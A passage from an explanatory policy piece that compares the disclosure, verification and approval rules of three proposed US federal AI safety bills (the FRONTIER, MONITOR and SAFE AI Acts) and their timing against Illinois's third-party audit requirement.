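| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, model cards, risk frameworks, continuing assessments and incident reports | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Enough for the regulator to decide whether to approve each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
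| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incidents and more about their work; if the regulator required it, limits on how fast capabilities would grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

The FRONTIER entries on disclosure come from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to existing state laws, and its July text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Its main addition for most of the country would be outside checks on what developers report.

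Schiff's MONITOR Act would give developers a much stronger reason to be candid. A developer that gave the licensing body too little evidence could lose months of sales while it waited for approval, whereas one that leaves something out of a California report risks a fine it could easily pay. But the Act would also give developers a stronger reason to hide bad results, so the regulator would need to see the raw records as well as the application.

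The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published as a discussion draft, relies least on written reports. Government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release, so they could see much of what a quarterly summary might omit. The regulator could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI research, so it would need to find out how much people actually review. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

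Even this proposal might not qualify as equivalent in Illinois. The state wants third-party audits, and its officials would have to decide whether evaluators employed by the federal government count as a third party.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but criticise its timetable because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must also be reintroduced. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as early as March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, eight months after the audit requirement in Illinois.
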